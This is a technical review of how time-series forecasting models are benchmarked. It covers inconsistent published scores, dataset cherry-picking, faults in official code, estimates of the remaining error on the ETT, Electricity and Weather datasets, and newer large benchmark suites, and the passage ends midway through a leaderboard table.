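Many papers report DLinear's error on Weather at the 96-step horizon, but they give two different values. Zeng and colleagues gave the model 336 past steps and reported an MSE of 0.176. The 2023 paper that introduced TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, gave every model 96 past steps, and DLinear's MSE rose to 0.196. Papers that used shared settings still listed 0.195 or 0.196 in 2024. Others, including *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* (2024), list 0.176, and at least one paper contains both values.

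To make the comparison fair, the TimesNet paper gave all the models the same input window and the same input and output layers. But Zeng and colleagues had already reported that DLinear underfits with short windows, so the shared window put it at a known disadvantage. The practice spread widely. According to Abdelmalak (2025), in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*, most methods are compared using a window of 96 steps.

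PatchTST's lead over DLinear on this task depends on which DLinear score an author copies. *Self-Supervised Learning for Time Series* lists PatchTST's error as 0.149, which is 24% lower than a DLinear score of 0.196 but only 15% lower than one of 0.176.

The score of 0.168 from Brigato and colleagues' own search is probably close to the best that one linear formula shared by all channels can do. Ait Yahia and colleagues calculated the exact solution for such a formula, with 720 past steps as input, and also got 0.168. Moretti and colleagues got a lower score, 0.144, using a linear model with separate weights for each channel.

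### Missing baselines and misleading charts

N-BEATS ranked among the top three in both of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, but the papers that introduced the recent leaders generally leave it out. An audit can identify this omission, but only new runs could show where N-BEATS would have ranked.

Some benchmark papers draw conclusions that overlook a model in their own results. The BasicTS+ and TFB papers report that recent transformers did worse than earlier methods, but in their experiments PatchTST, then the most recent of the long-term transformers, outperformed its competitors. BasicTS+ also recommends linear models for series without clear patterns, based on an analysis that left out PatchTST. In the full results, PatchTST did about as well as the linear models on such series.

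Both groups also based conclusions on a single horizon. BasicTS+ tested long-term forecasts only at 336 steps, and TFB analyzed data characteristics only at 96 steps, although its tables cover all four horizons. This can be risky because rankings can change with the horizons included. When Brigato and colleagues dropped the 336-step results in their horizon experiment, DLinear moved from last place to first.

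Charts can mislead even when the table beside them is complete. The iTransformer and TFB papers used radar charts, which plot each dataset or type of data on its own spoke. Both papers used absolute scales. In Brigato and colleagues' own test, absolute scales distorted the gaps between models.

### Choosing datasets to make a model win

*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues, AAAI 2025) examines how many models an author could present as the best by choosing which datasets to report.

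The comparison covered 13 methods. Seven were classical, such as exponential smoothing (ETS) and a forecast that repeats last season's value. The other six were neural networks, namely Informer, a plain recurrent network, a convolutional network (TCN), DeepAR, TiDE and N-HiTS, a successor to N-BEATS. The paper's table lists 14 datasets, although its text mentions 13. Most are large collections of short series, such as monthly tourism figures, and the horizons run from 6 to 48 steps. The error measure was SMAPE, which scales each error by the size of the true and forecast values.

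Roque and colleagues then looked for the subsets of the datasets on which each method ranked highest. With three datasets, a common number in published papers, 54% of the methods (seven of 13) could come first and 92% could reach the top three. With four datasets, the shares were 46% and 77%. The risk of wrongly naming a method the best fell by about 40% when they used six datasets instead of three.

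Testing on more datasets makes it harder to pick a set that favors a weak method, even though there are more sets to choose from. Fourteen datasets contain 364 sets of three and 3,003 sets of six, but a weak method has to do well on all or most of the chosen datasets, and six such datasets are harder to find than three. A few methods could still come first on larger sets, including Informer with five datasets and TCN with six, although each of these two ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets. N-HiTS and ETS had the best median ranks, and ETS's rank varied less.

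These percentages are upper limits, because they measure what a determined author could do rather than what authors have done. They also depend on which models are compared. Several nearly equal models could each come first somewhere, whereas a method that repeats last season's value rarely will.

Choosing datasets to favor one model is easier when the models' scores are close. In a recalculation from Brigato and colleagues' retuned scores, each of the five models can come first by average rank on best-run MSE, given the right six of the 14 datasets. DLinear ranks last on the full set. Leaving out ETTh1, ETTh2, the Beijing air data and the pedestrian counts moves it to first, with an average rank of 2.8 against 2.9 for TimeXer, and the remaining ten datasets would look like an unusually thorough test.

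Later work supports the general concern, though it approaches it differently:

- Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025), in *Modelradar*, found that ETS and Theta, another classical method, were notably more robust than other approaches when the data contained anomalies. This fits the earlier finding that classical methods depend less on the choice of datasets.
- *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) looks for small sets of datasets that preserve the ranking from a full benchmark. Its selection uses only features of the data, so nobody can choose datasets by looking at the scores. The tests cover time series classification, recommendation and language processing, but not forecasting.
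- Islam and Mohammed cite a similar result on detecting attacks on power systems, where each of eight evaluation choices moved or reversed a result while the models stayed the same.

None of these studies repeats Roque and colleagues' search with the newer long-term forecasters. The recalculation above does, but only for five models and one set of scores.

### What the code reveals

Some differences between published results are visible only in the code. Ait Yahia and colleagues examined the official code of 16 models, most of them small networks built for efficiency. As of September 2026, six of the 16 still discarded the last incomplete batch of test windows by default: RLinear, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. RLinear's code predates the first report of this fault. A seventh model, S-Mamba, has the same option switched on but tests one window at a time, so it loses nothing.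 The sample is not random, so these numbers can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole field.

Reports of model size are even less consistent. FITS, a small model that works on the low frequencies of a series, has 462 parameters on Electricity according to one paper and 133,600 according to another, a factor of 289. The two papers used different horizons, but the official code gives 11,800 parameters for the shorter one and 21,000 for the longer one, so the difference in horizon accounts for less than a factor of two. Other possible causes include different frequency cut-offs, separate weights for each channel, and whether a complex number counts as one parameter or two, but the papers don't state which applies.

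The published paper for PhaseFormer, another small model, lists 1,156 parameters for Traffic, but the released script for that dataset builds networks with about 38,700 or 276,000, depending on the horizon. Ait Yahia and colleagues could not determine which version produced the published scores, and they call this a reproducibility gap, not an error. The difference in size may not affect PhaseFormer's accuracy much. In the PhaseFormer paper's own tests at the 96-step horizon, a version with 37,000 parameters had an MSE of 0.360 and one with 1,700 had 0.361.

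### Explanations that need no bad intent

Papers and code record what authors did, but rarely why. Most of the patterns above have ordinary explanations.

Computing demands can be a reason to limit comparisons. A paper that compares ten models on eight datasets at four horizons must train 320 networks before any tuning, and some models need far more memory than others. Leaving out a dataset can also be reasonable, for example ILI, because it is very short.

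Copying scores from earlier papers saves that computing time and protects authors from accusations that they ran a rival model badly. But the new tables then include results produced under old settings. The xPatch paper says it keeps the faulty test setting to match published baselines, and it links to separate results obtained without that setting. Correcting the fault for one model while copying the other scores would make the comparison less fair.

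Publication also selects for wins. Ross (2024), in *Time series benchmarks are broken*, jokes that to get a paper accepted, "you'll need to make sure your model is all bold". Bold type usually marks the best score in a table. If reviewers prefer winners and researchers drop designs that don't win, published win rates will be high even if researchers report every result for the designs they publish. A survey of published papers can't distinguish this effect from selective reporting, because the designs that lost are missing from those papers.

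Auditors could check more rankings if more leaderboards published each model's score on each dataset or series. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) recalculated several rankings from such scores, and the results matched the published table of the BOOM leaderboard and all 45 past versions of the TIME leaderboard. TSLib and TFB don't publish scores in this form, so outsiders can't check their rankings in the same way.

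### Tasks that nobody faces

A paper can tune competing models fairly and report every result but still measure the wrong thing. Ross, who used to work on electricity prices, gives an example. Traders in Europe buy and sell most power at an auction held around noon on the day before delivery. They need one forecast a day, made before the auction, for the 24 hours starting at midnight, which are steps 13 to 36 in hourly data. The usual benchmark, which the TimeXer paper also uses, tests forecasts of steps 1 to 24, with a new forecast every hour. At noon, traders already know the first 12 of those prices, because the previous day's auction set them.

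TimeXer might still do well on the real task, and the ranking might even be the same. But the published scores can't show whether the ranking would hold, because they partly depend on accuracy a few hours ahead, which has no value to someone bidding in the auction.

Exchange rates behave much like a random walk, in which each step is independent of the past, so the best forecast on the Exchange dataset is usually the last known value. Ross points out that many papers, including those on iTransformer and Autoformer, don't report this forecast as a baseline. Without it, readers can't tell whether any of the tested models has learned something useful.

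On Exchange, the simple forecast has a lower error at 96 steps than the retuned PatchTST and DLinear. Zeng and colleagues found much the same with older networks. Ait Yahia and colleagues also calculated the simple forecast's error at 720 steps and got an MSE of 0.810, about half that of the retuned PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer. Only DLinear did better, and its score at that horizon is oddly low. A model that ranks first on Exchange may therefore still be less accurate than the simple forecast.

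Ross also objects to averaging the error over the forecast horizon. Two 100-step forecasts can have the same average error even if one is moderately accurate throughout and the other is very accurate at first and useless later. A results table shows them as equal, but someone who needs the value 100 steps ahead can use only the first.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto extend this argument to the average over test windows. They plot DLinear's best, typical and worst forecasts of oil temperature in ETTm2, and forecast quality varies greatly between windows. Some bad scores come from sudden jumps or outliers that a good model might smooth over.

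A few such windows can decide a ranking, just as one dataset with large errors can. Suppose that 1% of the windows contain irregular events and have an MSE of 10, and the rest have an MSE of 0.15. The average is 0.249, and the irregular windows account for 40% of it. A second model that lowers the error by 5% on ordinary windows but raises it by 10% on irregular ones has an average of 0.251, so it ranks lower despite being better on 99% of the windows. Whether it should rank lower depends on the user, since a grid operator, for example, may care most about the irregular events.

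Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto propose that researchers also report whether forecasts preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and whether they lead to better decisions. They cite the moving averages that investors use to follow trends. Trading rules based on these can be profitable even though nobody designed the averages to minimise forecast error. This shows that accuracy and usefulness can differ, but Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto do not show that a decision-based score would rank the standard models differently.

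Some users need a model that performs well on average across many fields. Ma and colleagues, who want researchers to compare models within individual fields, accept that strong general baselines have value, for instance as a starting point for someone new to a field. But they argue that gains on averaged benchmarks rarely carry over to settings where practitioners have more context.

Adding measures of how well forecasts capture trends and seasonality and support decisions would bring scores closer to what users need. It would also give authors more chances to find a comparison in which their model ranks first, unless they choose the measures before seeing the results.

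## Estimates of how much error is left to remove on ETT, Electricity and Weather

Many researchers explain the small margins in recent results tables by calling the standard datasets saturated. The word can stand for three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Gains have slowed, so each new model lowers the best error by less than earlier ones did. The evidence for this is a history of best scores under comparable conditions.
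- Models have reached the error floor, so nobody could forecast noticeably better from the same inputs. This requires an estimate of the floor that does not depend on how well existing models happen to do.
- The benchmark no longer separates the leading models, because their scores differ by less than the noise. This requires a measurement of the noise.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Gains can slow because researchers are all trying similar designs, even if error is still far above the lowest achievable level. Models can also perform too similarly to tell apart even when a new idea would halve their error.

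The error floor has an exact definition. If x stands for everything a model receives as input and y for the value to forecast, the best forecast under squared error is the average of y over all cases with that x. As Feng and colleagues set out, the lowest possible MSE is then:

E[(y − E[y | x])²]

Nobody can calculate the lowest achievable error directly for real data, because the same input hardly ever occurs twice. This floor also depends on which inputs a model receives. It may be lower for a model that receives a temperature forecast along with past electricity use than for one that receives past use alone. Ma and colleagues argue that general-purpose forecasters have extra error they can't avoid because they leave such information out.

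Forecasting has no obvious best score equivalent to 100% accuracy in image recognition. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for foundation models, points out that forecasting also has no human standard to serve as an upper limit.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found nearly half of them saturated. By their definition, the top models on a saturated benchmark are statistically indistinguishable and also close to a ceiling. If the models are indistinguishable but the ceiling may be far off, they call the benchmark stagnated. In practice they use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so their index measures only how well a benchmark separates models. It divides the gap between the best model and a lower-ranked one, by default the fifth, by the standard error of that gap. With R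 for the result:

index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. On Weather at the 96-step horizon, the index depends on which models are compared. PatchTST leads TimeXer by 0.0017 in the retuned scores of Brigato and colleagues, and its error varies by about 0.0024 between seeds. If that is the standard deviation for both models, the standard error of the gap between single runs is 0.0034 and R is 0.5. The index is then 0.78, which counts as high saturation, so Weather cannot separate these two models. DLinear is 0.022 behind PatchTST, and the index for that pair is practically zero, so Weather can still separate them.

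### Gains on ETT since 2022

The best-known attempt to estimate how much error is left to remove is *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from the group that also wrote the TSLib survey. It begins with the history of published scores. On ETT, new models lowered the MSE, averaged over the four usual horizons, by 14.98% in 2022, 7.77% in 2023, 3.93% in 2024 and 3.51% in 2025.

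Together these gains reduced the error by about 27%. They clearly slowed, but the last two figures are close, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much improvement is left. If the yearly gain halves every year from 3.51%, all future models together will lower the error by only about another 3.5%. If it stays at 3.51%, they will lower it by 16% in five years.

Past reductions in error also reflect both better designs and better tuning. When Brigato and colleagues retuned iTransformer, its average error on ETT was 10% lower than the published score, almost three times the gain reported for 2025.

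### How the accuracy law works

Wang and colleagues then looked for a property of a series that would predict the lowest error that current networks can reach on it. They call the property window-wise pattern complexity, and compute it in four steps:

1. Cut the series into overlapping windows that cover both the input and the forecast. With 96 steps of each, a window has 192 steps.
2. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites each window as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Keep the strength (amplitude) of each wave and discard its timing (phase). Each window i becomes a list of amplitudes, Aᵢ.
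3. Average these lists over all N windows to get Ā.
4. Take the average squared distance between the windows' lists and Ā.

Complexity = (1/N) Σ ‖Aᵢ − Ā‖²

An hourly series that repeats exactly the same daily cycle has a complexity of zero, because every window contains eight full days and starting at a different hour changes only the phases. Complexity rises if the daily cycle is stronger in some windows than in others, or if the level of the series drifts.

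To relate complexity to error, Wang and colleagues took 940 series from LOTSA, a large public archive covering traffic, energy, climate and other fields. They used up to 20 series from each dataset, all with at least 5,000 steps. They trained DLinear, PatchTST, TimeMixer, xPatch and TimeMixer++ separately on each series, 4,700 networks in all, and kept the lowest of the five test errors for each series. Every network took 96 steps as input and forecast the next 96.

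Traditional measures of predictability did poorly. A standard test of whether a series is stationary, for example, had a correlation of only −0.12 with log(MSE + 1). For complexity, the correlation was 0.78, so it accounts for about 60% of the variation. A further test found no sign that the relationship was curved. Wang and colleagues call the result the accuracy law:

MSE ≈ exp(0.0053 × complexity) − 1

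The formula gives a lowest MSE of about 0.30 for a series with a complexity of 50, about 0.70 for a complexity of 100, and 4.1 for a complexity of 309, where the fitted range ends.

They then calculated the complexity of every channel in the standard datasets and checked whether the best of the five networks had an error below the curve.

| Dataset | Channels below the curve | All channels | Share |
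|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| ETTh2 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| ETTm1 | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| ETTm2 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Electricity | 314 | 321 | 98% |
| Weather | 20 | 21 | 95% |
| Exchange | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Traffic | 677 | 862 | 79% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that forecasts on ETT, Electricity, Weather and Exchange have probably reached the limits of predictability. They see room for improvement on Traffic, where 185 sensors lie above the curve, perhaps because nearby roads affect each other and the networks forecast each sensor separately. Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that accuracy on ETT, Electricity and Weather is unlikely to improve. Even if the law holds, that is doubtful for ETTh1, where three of the seven channels lie above the curve.

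### Why the curve is not a floor

The curve runs through the middle of the 940 points, so many lie below it. It describes the error that the best of five existing networks typically reaches on series of a given complexity. A channel below the curve has a lower error than is typical, but that doesn't show whether a better model could lower it further. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest of five errors is only a substitute for the unknown optimum. Yet they count a dataset as approaching saturation if its errors are close to the curve and as saturated if most are well below it. They therefore treat only errors above the curve as a sign of room for improvement.

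A similar relationship holds for each of the five networks alone, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. Someone could therefore have fitted such a curve to DLinear's errors in 2022 and called it the limit. When Wang and colleagues added the networks one at a time in order of release, the shape of the curve stayed the same and its coefficient changed only slightly. This is good evidence that gains since DLinear have been small on a wide range of series, at least with 96 steps of input, but it is weak evidence about the lowest achievable error.

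Complexity is also an imperfect measure of how hard a series is to forecast. If a daily cycle slowly grows towards summer and shrinks towards winter, a model can forecast the next four days almost perfectly, because the last four show the cycle's current size. The series may still have high complexity, because its summer windows differ from its winter ones. Pure noise, in contrast, is harder to forecast than its complexity suggests. With the usual variance-preserving scaling of the Fourier transform, a series of independent random values with a variance of 1 has a complexity of about 41. The law gives an MSE of about 0.25 for it, although no model can get below 1.

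In Wang and colleagues' comparison of variants, complexity calculated from the forecast part of the windows alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the error, compared with 0.54 for the input part alone. So the law again seems to depend mostly on how much the future varies, whereas the floor depends on how much of that variation can be predicted from the past.

The law also covers only single series without outside inputs, which Wang and colleagues name as its main limitation. Links between channels are weak in the standard datasets, so leaving out other channels may matter little there, but calendar inputs alone lowered errors by up to 14% in experiments by Moretti and colleagues. The fitted coefficient falls with a longer lookback, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better forecasts from longer inputs. If they are right, the errors at 96 steps were above the minimum achievable with more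 history. The coefficient is 0.0030 at a horizon of 336 steps, but this doesn't mean that longer forecasts are easier, because complexity tends to grow with the length of the window.

Part of the remaining error also comes from the models and not the data. The expected squared error of a forecast is the sum of three terms:

error = noise in the data + bias² + variance of the forecast

The variance is how much forecasts would change if the network started from another seed or trained on other months. Averaging several forecasts can reduce it. Lu and colleagues build on this with their variance reduction hypothesis, that neural forecasters need to produce and combine several forecasts. Their model, ReNF, has an error on Electricity about 9% below that of the best model retuned by Brigato and colleagues, although 98% of the dataset's channels are supposedly at their limit.

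Some error above the floor may still be impossible to remove in practice. Ma and colleagues argue that the error from learning on a limited record shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the length of time the record covers, so halving it would take a record four times as long. Extra sensors or more frequent readings from the same months would add little. The error of a model trained on the 12 months in ETTh1's training set might therefore stay well above the floor whatever the model's design.

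### A difficulty score for every test window

Feng and colleagues take a different approach and estimate the difficulty of each test window from the window itself. They compare the past x with the true future y at each frequency f. The squared coherence γ²(f), a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the future's variation at that frequency that a fixed linear formula could explain from the past. With S(f) for the future's variation at that frequency, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages, their reference error is:

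reference MSE = (ȳ − x̄)² + Σ S(f) · (1 − γ²(f))

Suppose the future part of a window has a variance of 0.5, the past explains 80% of it, and the average level shifts by 0.3. The squared shift is 0.09 and the unexplained variance is 0.10, so the reference error is 0.19. Dividing this by the variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives a predictability score of 0.62.

In simulations with a known amount of noise, the error of the best linear forecaster stayed above the reference and approached it as the noise shrank. Feng and colleagues then tested iTransformer, PatchTST, TimesNet, DLinear and TimeMixer on real data. They set the lookback equal to the horizon and kept the last test batch. The correlation between the reference and a model's actual error was typically around 0.8 or higher. Depending on the horizon, predictability was 0.75 to 0.83 on Electricity, 0.37 to 0.42 on ETTh1 and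 0.23 to 0.35 on Weather.

Feng and colleagues call the reference a lower bound for linear forecasters, but real models often go below it. At the 96-step horizon, the best of the five did so on three of six datasets:

| Dataset | Reference MSE | Lowest MSE of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.354 | 0.381 |
| ETTh2 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| ETTm1 | 0.228 | 0.322 |
| ETTm2 | 0.175 | 0.176 |
| Electricity | 0.239 | 0.148 |
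| Weather | 0.185 | 0.169 |

Across the six datasets and four horizons, the best model's error is below the reference in 14 of 24 cases, and the average error of the five models is below it in nine. A trained network can beat the reference because it has learned from months of data, whereas the reference is computed from a single window, with every shift in level treated as unpredictable. Feng and colleagues describe the reference as a conservative substitute for the true bound.

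The reference can also be too low, because its calculation uses the true future, which no forecaster has. The gap of 0.094 on ETTm1 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much error is left to remove. On the same dataset, the reference rises from 0.307 at 192 steps to 0.513 at 336 steps, then falls to 0.436 at 720 steps, while the models' average error rises steadily from 0.353 to 0.385 to 0.449.

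The method is more convincing as a way to sort easy windows from hard ones. On ETTh1 at the 96-step horizon, the five models' average errors all lie between 0.381 and 0.391. But when Feng and colleagues grouped the test windows by predictability, TimesNet had lower errors on the hard ones, and DLinear was competitive or better on the easy ones. A benchmark average can therefore show two models as nearly tied even when one is better for a user with mostly hard windows.

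Forecasting difficulty also changes over time. On one ETTh1 channel, the errors of DLinear and PatchTST both rose sharply in periods when the past explained less of the future. A model's average score therefore depends on how many such periods fall in the four test months, and the ranking of two models with different strengths may too.

### Daily cycles and plain autoregression

Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeking SOTA* that such different models reach similar scores because strong, regular cycles dominate most of the standard datasets, and simple methods capture these cycles as well as elaborate networks do.

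Their evidence for the cycles is autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with a time-shifted copy of itself. On ETT, many channels have a peak at a shift of about one day in both the training and the test months. Traffic and electricity use also follow the working week. The results for Weather, which has 144 steps per day, are more mixed. The autocorrelation of air temperature peaks at shifts of 141 steps in training and 140 in testing, but that of rainfall peaks at 15 and 17, and that of wind speed at 4 and 102. Exchange has no strong regular cycle, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

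For the comparison of errors, Saqur and colleagues collected published ETT scores for about 25 models and reran two of them, DLinear and SparseTSF, on the hourly datasets. Their simplest statistical method is autoregression, which the statistician Udny Yule introduced in 1927. It forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of the p most recent ones:

ŷₜ₊₁ = c + a₁yₜ + a₂yₜ₋₁ + … + aₚyₜ₋ₚ₊₁

To forecast further ahead, it treats its own forecasts as new data. The averages below, over the four horizons, come from their scores:

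| Model | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM, a small foundation model | 0.403 | **0.332** | **0.340** | **0.252** | **0.332** |
| Autoregression | **0.396** | 0.340 | 0.357 | 0.255 | 0.337 |
| TimeMixer++ | 0.419 | 0.339 | 0.369 | 0.269 | 0.349 |
| DLinear, original scores | 0.423 | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.267 | 0.370 |
| iTransformer | 0.454 | 0.383 | 0.410 | 0.288 | 0.384 |
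| PatchTST | 0.507 | 0.391 | 0.402 | 0.290 | 0.397 |
| DLinear, another team's run | 0.461 | 0.563 | 0.404 | 0.354 | 0.446 |

Autoregression beats iTransformer and PatchTST on all four datasets, and it beats TimeMixer++, a network from 2025, on three. But the table overstates its lead because the scores come from different setups. PatchTST's mean is 0.397 in the table but 0.336 in the retuning by Brigato and colleagues, where it was the best of five models on ETT. Autoregression's mean is 0.337. This suggests that autoregression, a method almost a century old, matches well-tuned networks on ETT.

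The two rows for DLinear show how much the setup matters. Their means, 0.370 and 0.446, differ by more than those of autoregression and PatchTST. On ETTh2 at the 720-step horizon, DLinear has an MSE of 0.605 in its original paper, 0.743 in Saqur and colleagues' own run and 0.839 in the other team's. SparseTSF, a model with fewer than 1,000 parameters, went from a published 0.307 to 0.383 on the same task.

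Saqur and colleagues give no errors for Electricity or Weather, so their argument for those datasets relies only on the cycles. Moretti and colleagues' results supply some of the missing evidence. At the 96-step horizon, their linear regression with separate weights was about as accurate as the networks on Weather, but its error on Electricity was about 7% higher than PatchTST's.

A tie between autoregression and modern networks has two possible explanations. The daily and weekly cycles may be nearly all that anyone can predict from these inputs, in which case little error is left to remove. Or there may be more to predict, and none of the models has learned it. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Networks can find structure that a linear formula misses when the data contain it, as they did in Abdelmalak and colleagues' chaotic systems. In comments that Saqur and colleagues published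 with their paper, a reviewer similarly noted that classical methods have limitations with many channels or rich outside signals.

Saqur and colleagues want researchers to replace or extend the standard datasets with less regular series, and to include well-tuned classical methods in every comparison. These recommendations hold under either explanation.

Saqur and colleagues also warn that a high average can hide mediocre results on every task. In a thought experiment, one of them competes with Usain Bolt, Lionel Messi, Magnus Carlsen and other champions across running, cricket, football and chess. With a suitable weighting, that author comes first with 0.98, ahead of Carlsen's 0.96, despite losing to a specialist in almost every event. The weights are invented, but the example is based on a known statistical result. When someone estimates three or more quantities at once, pulling all the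 estimates towards a common value can lower the total squared error while making some individual estimates worse. Saqur and colleagues suspect that foundation models trained on many kinds of series gain some of their average accuracy in this way.

### The newest scores

The best scores on Weather are still falling, though very slowly, which suggests that models have not reached the error floor. In August 2025, *Stationarity Exploration for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reported an average MSE of 0.222 for its new network. In October 2026, the scores in *Beyond Static Positional Encoding* (2026) averaged 0.218, a reduction of about 2% in 14 months.

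At the 96-step horizon, recent networks and linear models have almost identical errors on Weather:

| Model | MSE |
|---|---|
| PatchTST (2022), as listed in *Beyond Static Positional Encoding* | 0.149 |
| PatchTST, retuned by Brigato and colleagues | 0.146 |
| New network in *Stationarity Exploration for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* | 0.144 |
| Linear regression with separate weights, from Moretti and colleagues | 0.144 |
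| New network in *Beyond Static Positional Encoding* | 0.142 |

The October 2026 network beats the PatchTST score in its own results table by 0.007, but it beats the retuned PatchTST by only 0.004 and a linear regression by only 0.002. An online listing gives the tuned linear models of Huang and colleagues an MSE of 0.141 on Weather. It doesn't state the horizon, but errors this low normally occur only at the shortest one. Because such different methods score so similarly, it is plausible that little error is left to remove on Weather at this horizon, at least for models that use only past values of the series. However, the scores could also be this close if all the methods missed the same structure in the data.

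One of the lowest errors on ETTh1 at the 96-step horizon comes from DLinear, an old linear model, trained with a new loss. *RI-Loss* (2025) replaced the usual MSE with a loss that also accounts for patterns in the residuals, the differences between forecasts and true values. This lowered DLinear's test MSE from 0.384 to 0.346, below all five models in Feng and colleagues' comparison and below their reference error of 0.354. The improvement was 9% at 192 steps, but only 1% at 336 and almost nothing at 720. If other teams can reproduce the short-horizon results, then even after several years of new architectures, a change of loss could still remove about 10% of a linear model's error at those horizons.

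The evidence is therefore strongest that gains have slowed. The leading models are also hard to tell apart by average error on some tasks, such as Weather at 96 steps. It is still unclear whether they have reached the lowest achievable error, but the results on Electricity and ETTh1 suggest that they had not when Wang and colleagues drew their curve.

### Model gaps compared with setup effects

For rankings, the distance to the floor matters less than the size of the gaps between models compared with the effects of setup. A reported gap is the sum of two parts:

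reported gap = true gap + advantage from the setup

As models improve, true gaps tend to shrink, but a poor choice of lookback window or learning rate can cost as much as before. Suppose that true gaps between pairs of models vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, that setup advantages vary around zero with a standard deviation of s, and that both are normal and independent. The share of a reported gap that is real, on average, is then:

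τ² / (τ² + s²)

The chance that the reported winner is really the better model is:

1/2 + arcsin(τ / √(τ² + s²)) / π

If setup advantages are typically 5% of the error, shrinking true gaps have the following effect:

| Typical true gap | Share of the reported gap that is real | Chance that the winner is really better |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 90% | 90% |
| 7.5% | 69% | 81% |
| 3.5% | 33% | 69% |
| 1% | 4% | 56% |

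The first three rows are close to the yearly gains on ETT in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The calculation assumes that setups favour the new model no more often than its rivals, which is generous to published results. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto observe that authors claim superiority directly from marginal reductions in MSE. At a typical true gap of 1%, such a claim would be right only slightly more than half the time.

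Measured effects on the standard datasets are often larger than the 5% assumed here, and larger than the gaps between models:

| Task | Gap between models | Effect of one setup choice | Gap divided by effect | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 steps | 0.010 between the best and worst of five | 0.038 for DLinear with a new training loss | 0.26 | Feng and colleagues; *RI-Loss* |
| ETTh1, 336 steps | 0 to 0.031 between DLinear and iTransformer | 0.044 for DLinear with a different lookback | 0 to 0.70 | Feng and colleagues |
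| Weather, 96 steps | 0.007 between the October 2026 network and PatchTST | 0.030 for DLinear with tuned settings | 0.23 | *Beyond Static Positional Encoding*; Brigato and colleagues |
| ETT, all horizons | 0.013 between the best and worst of four retuned models | 0.039 for iTransformer after retuning | 0.33 | Brigato and colleagues |

These are some of the larger setup effects on record, so the ratios will be higher in many comparisons. A setup effect distorts a comparison only if it differs between the models. On ETTh1 at the 336-step horizon, DLinear and iTransformer both have an MSE of 0.491 with a lookback of 96 steps. With 336 steps, DLinear's error falls to 0.447 and iTransformer's to 0.471. DLinear therefore leads by 0.044 if only it gets the longer window and by 0.024 if both models do, while the two tie if both stay at 96.

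## Larger benchmarks and whether they make rankings reliable

If dropping one of eight or 14 datasets can change a ranking, a natural remedy is to use many more. Several groups have assembled suites of around 100 forecasting tasks, where a task is usually one dataset combined with one horizon. Rankings on these suites depend less on which datasets were chosen, but the larger number of tasks doesn't by itself correct for some models being better tuned than others. A new problem is that many of the ranked models may have been trained on the test series.

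### Four suites and their scores

The counts below come from Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, except for the 98 tasks of TIME, which come from *It's TIME*.

| Suite | Datasets | Tasks | Tasks with extra inputs | Forecasts scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFB | 41 | 116 | 0 | Single values |
| GIFT-Eval | 55 | 97 | 0 | Single values and quantiles |
| fev-bench | 96 | 100 | 46 | Single values and quantiles |
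| TIME | 50 | 98 | 0 | Single values and quantiles |

TFB contains 8,068 single series and 25 multi-channel datasets. It compares statistical methods with networks trained separately on each dataset. The other three suites mainly compare foundation models, which are trained once on a large collection of series and then forecast new ones, often with no further training (zero-shot). Covariates are extra inputs such as prices, promotions or weather. A quantile forecast gives a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability, such as 90%.

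GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME divide each model's error by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. For single values they use the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the mean absolute error divided by the typical error of a seasonal naive forecast. fev-bench then calculates a skill score over its R tasks, with E for the model's error on a task and B for the seasonal naive error:

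skill = 1 − exp[(1/R) Σ log(E/B)]

A skill score of 40% means the model's error is typically 40% below the seasonal naive error. The formula uses a geometric mean, so doubling the error on one task cancels out halving it on another. TIME also uses a geometric mean but does not subtract it from 1.

fev-bench also reports a win rate, the probability that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. With M models, this equals 1 − (average rank − 1)/(M − 1), so it shares the weakness of average ranks: it changes when someone adds or removes a rival.

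The suites cover many datasets but often test models on only a few periods from each. TIME's windows don't overlap, which avoids the inflated window counts of the older procedure. It tests models on 105 one-day forecasts for its Australian solar data but only three one-year forecasts for its monthly US housing data. fev-bench uses at most 20 windows per task. It uses only one for the daily sales data from the M5 competition, so models are tested on the same 28 days for all 30,490 series.

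fev-bench still includes the old ETT data from two electricity transformers, at four recording intervals, and the Weather data at three. Together these make up 7% of its tasks, compared with five-eighths of the score in a plain average over the eight standard datasets.

### Who leads, and by how much

Shchur and colleagues tested 21 models. The table shows the leading ones, with PatchTST and the seasonal naive forecast for comparison.

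| Model | Win rate, quantiles | Skill, quantiles | Win rate, MASE | Skill, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | **91.4%** | **47.3%** | **87.2%** | **35.5%** |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% | 77.0% | 30.0% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% | 70.5% | 27.8% |
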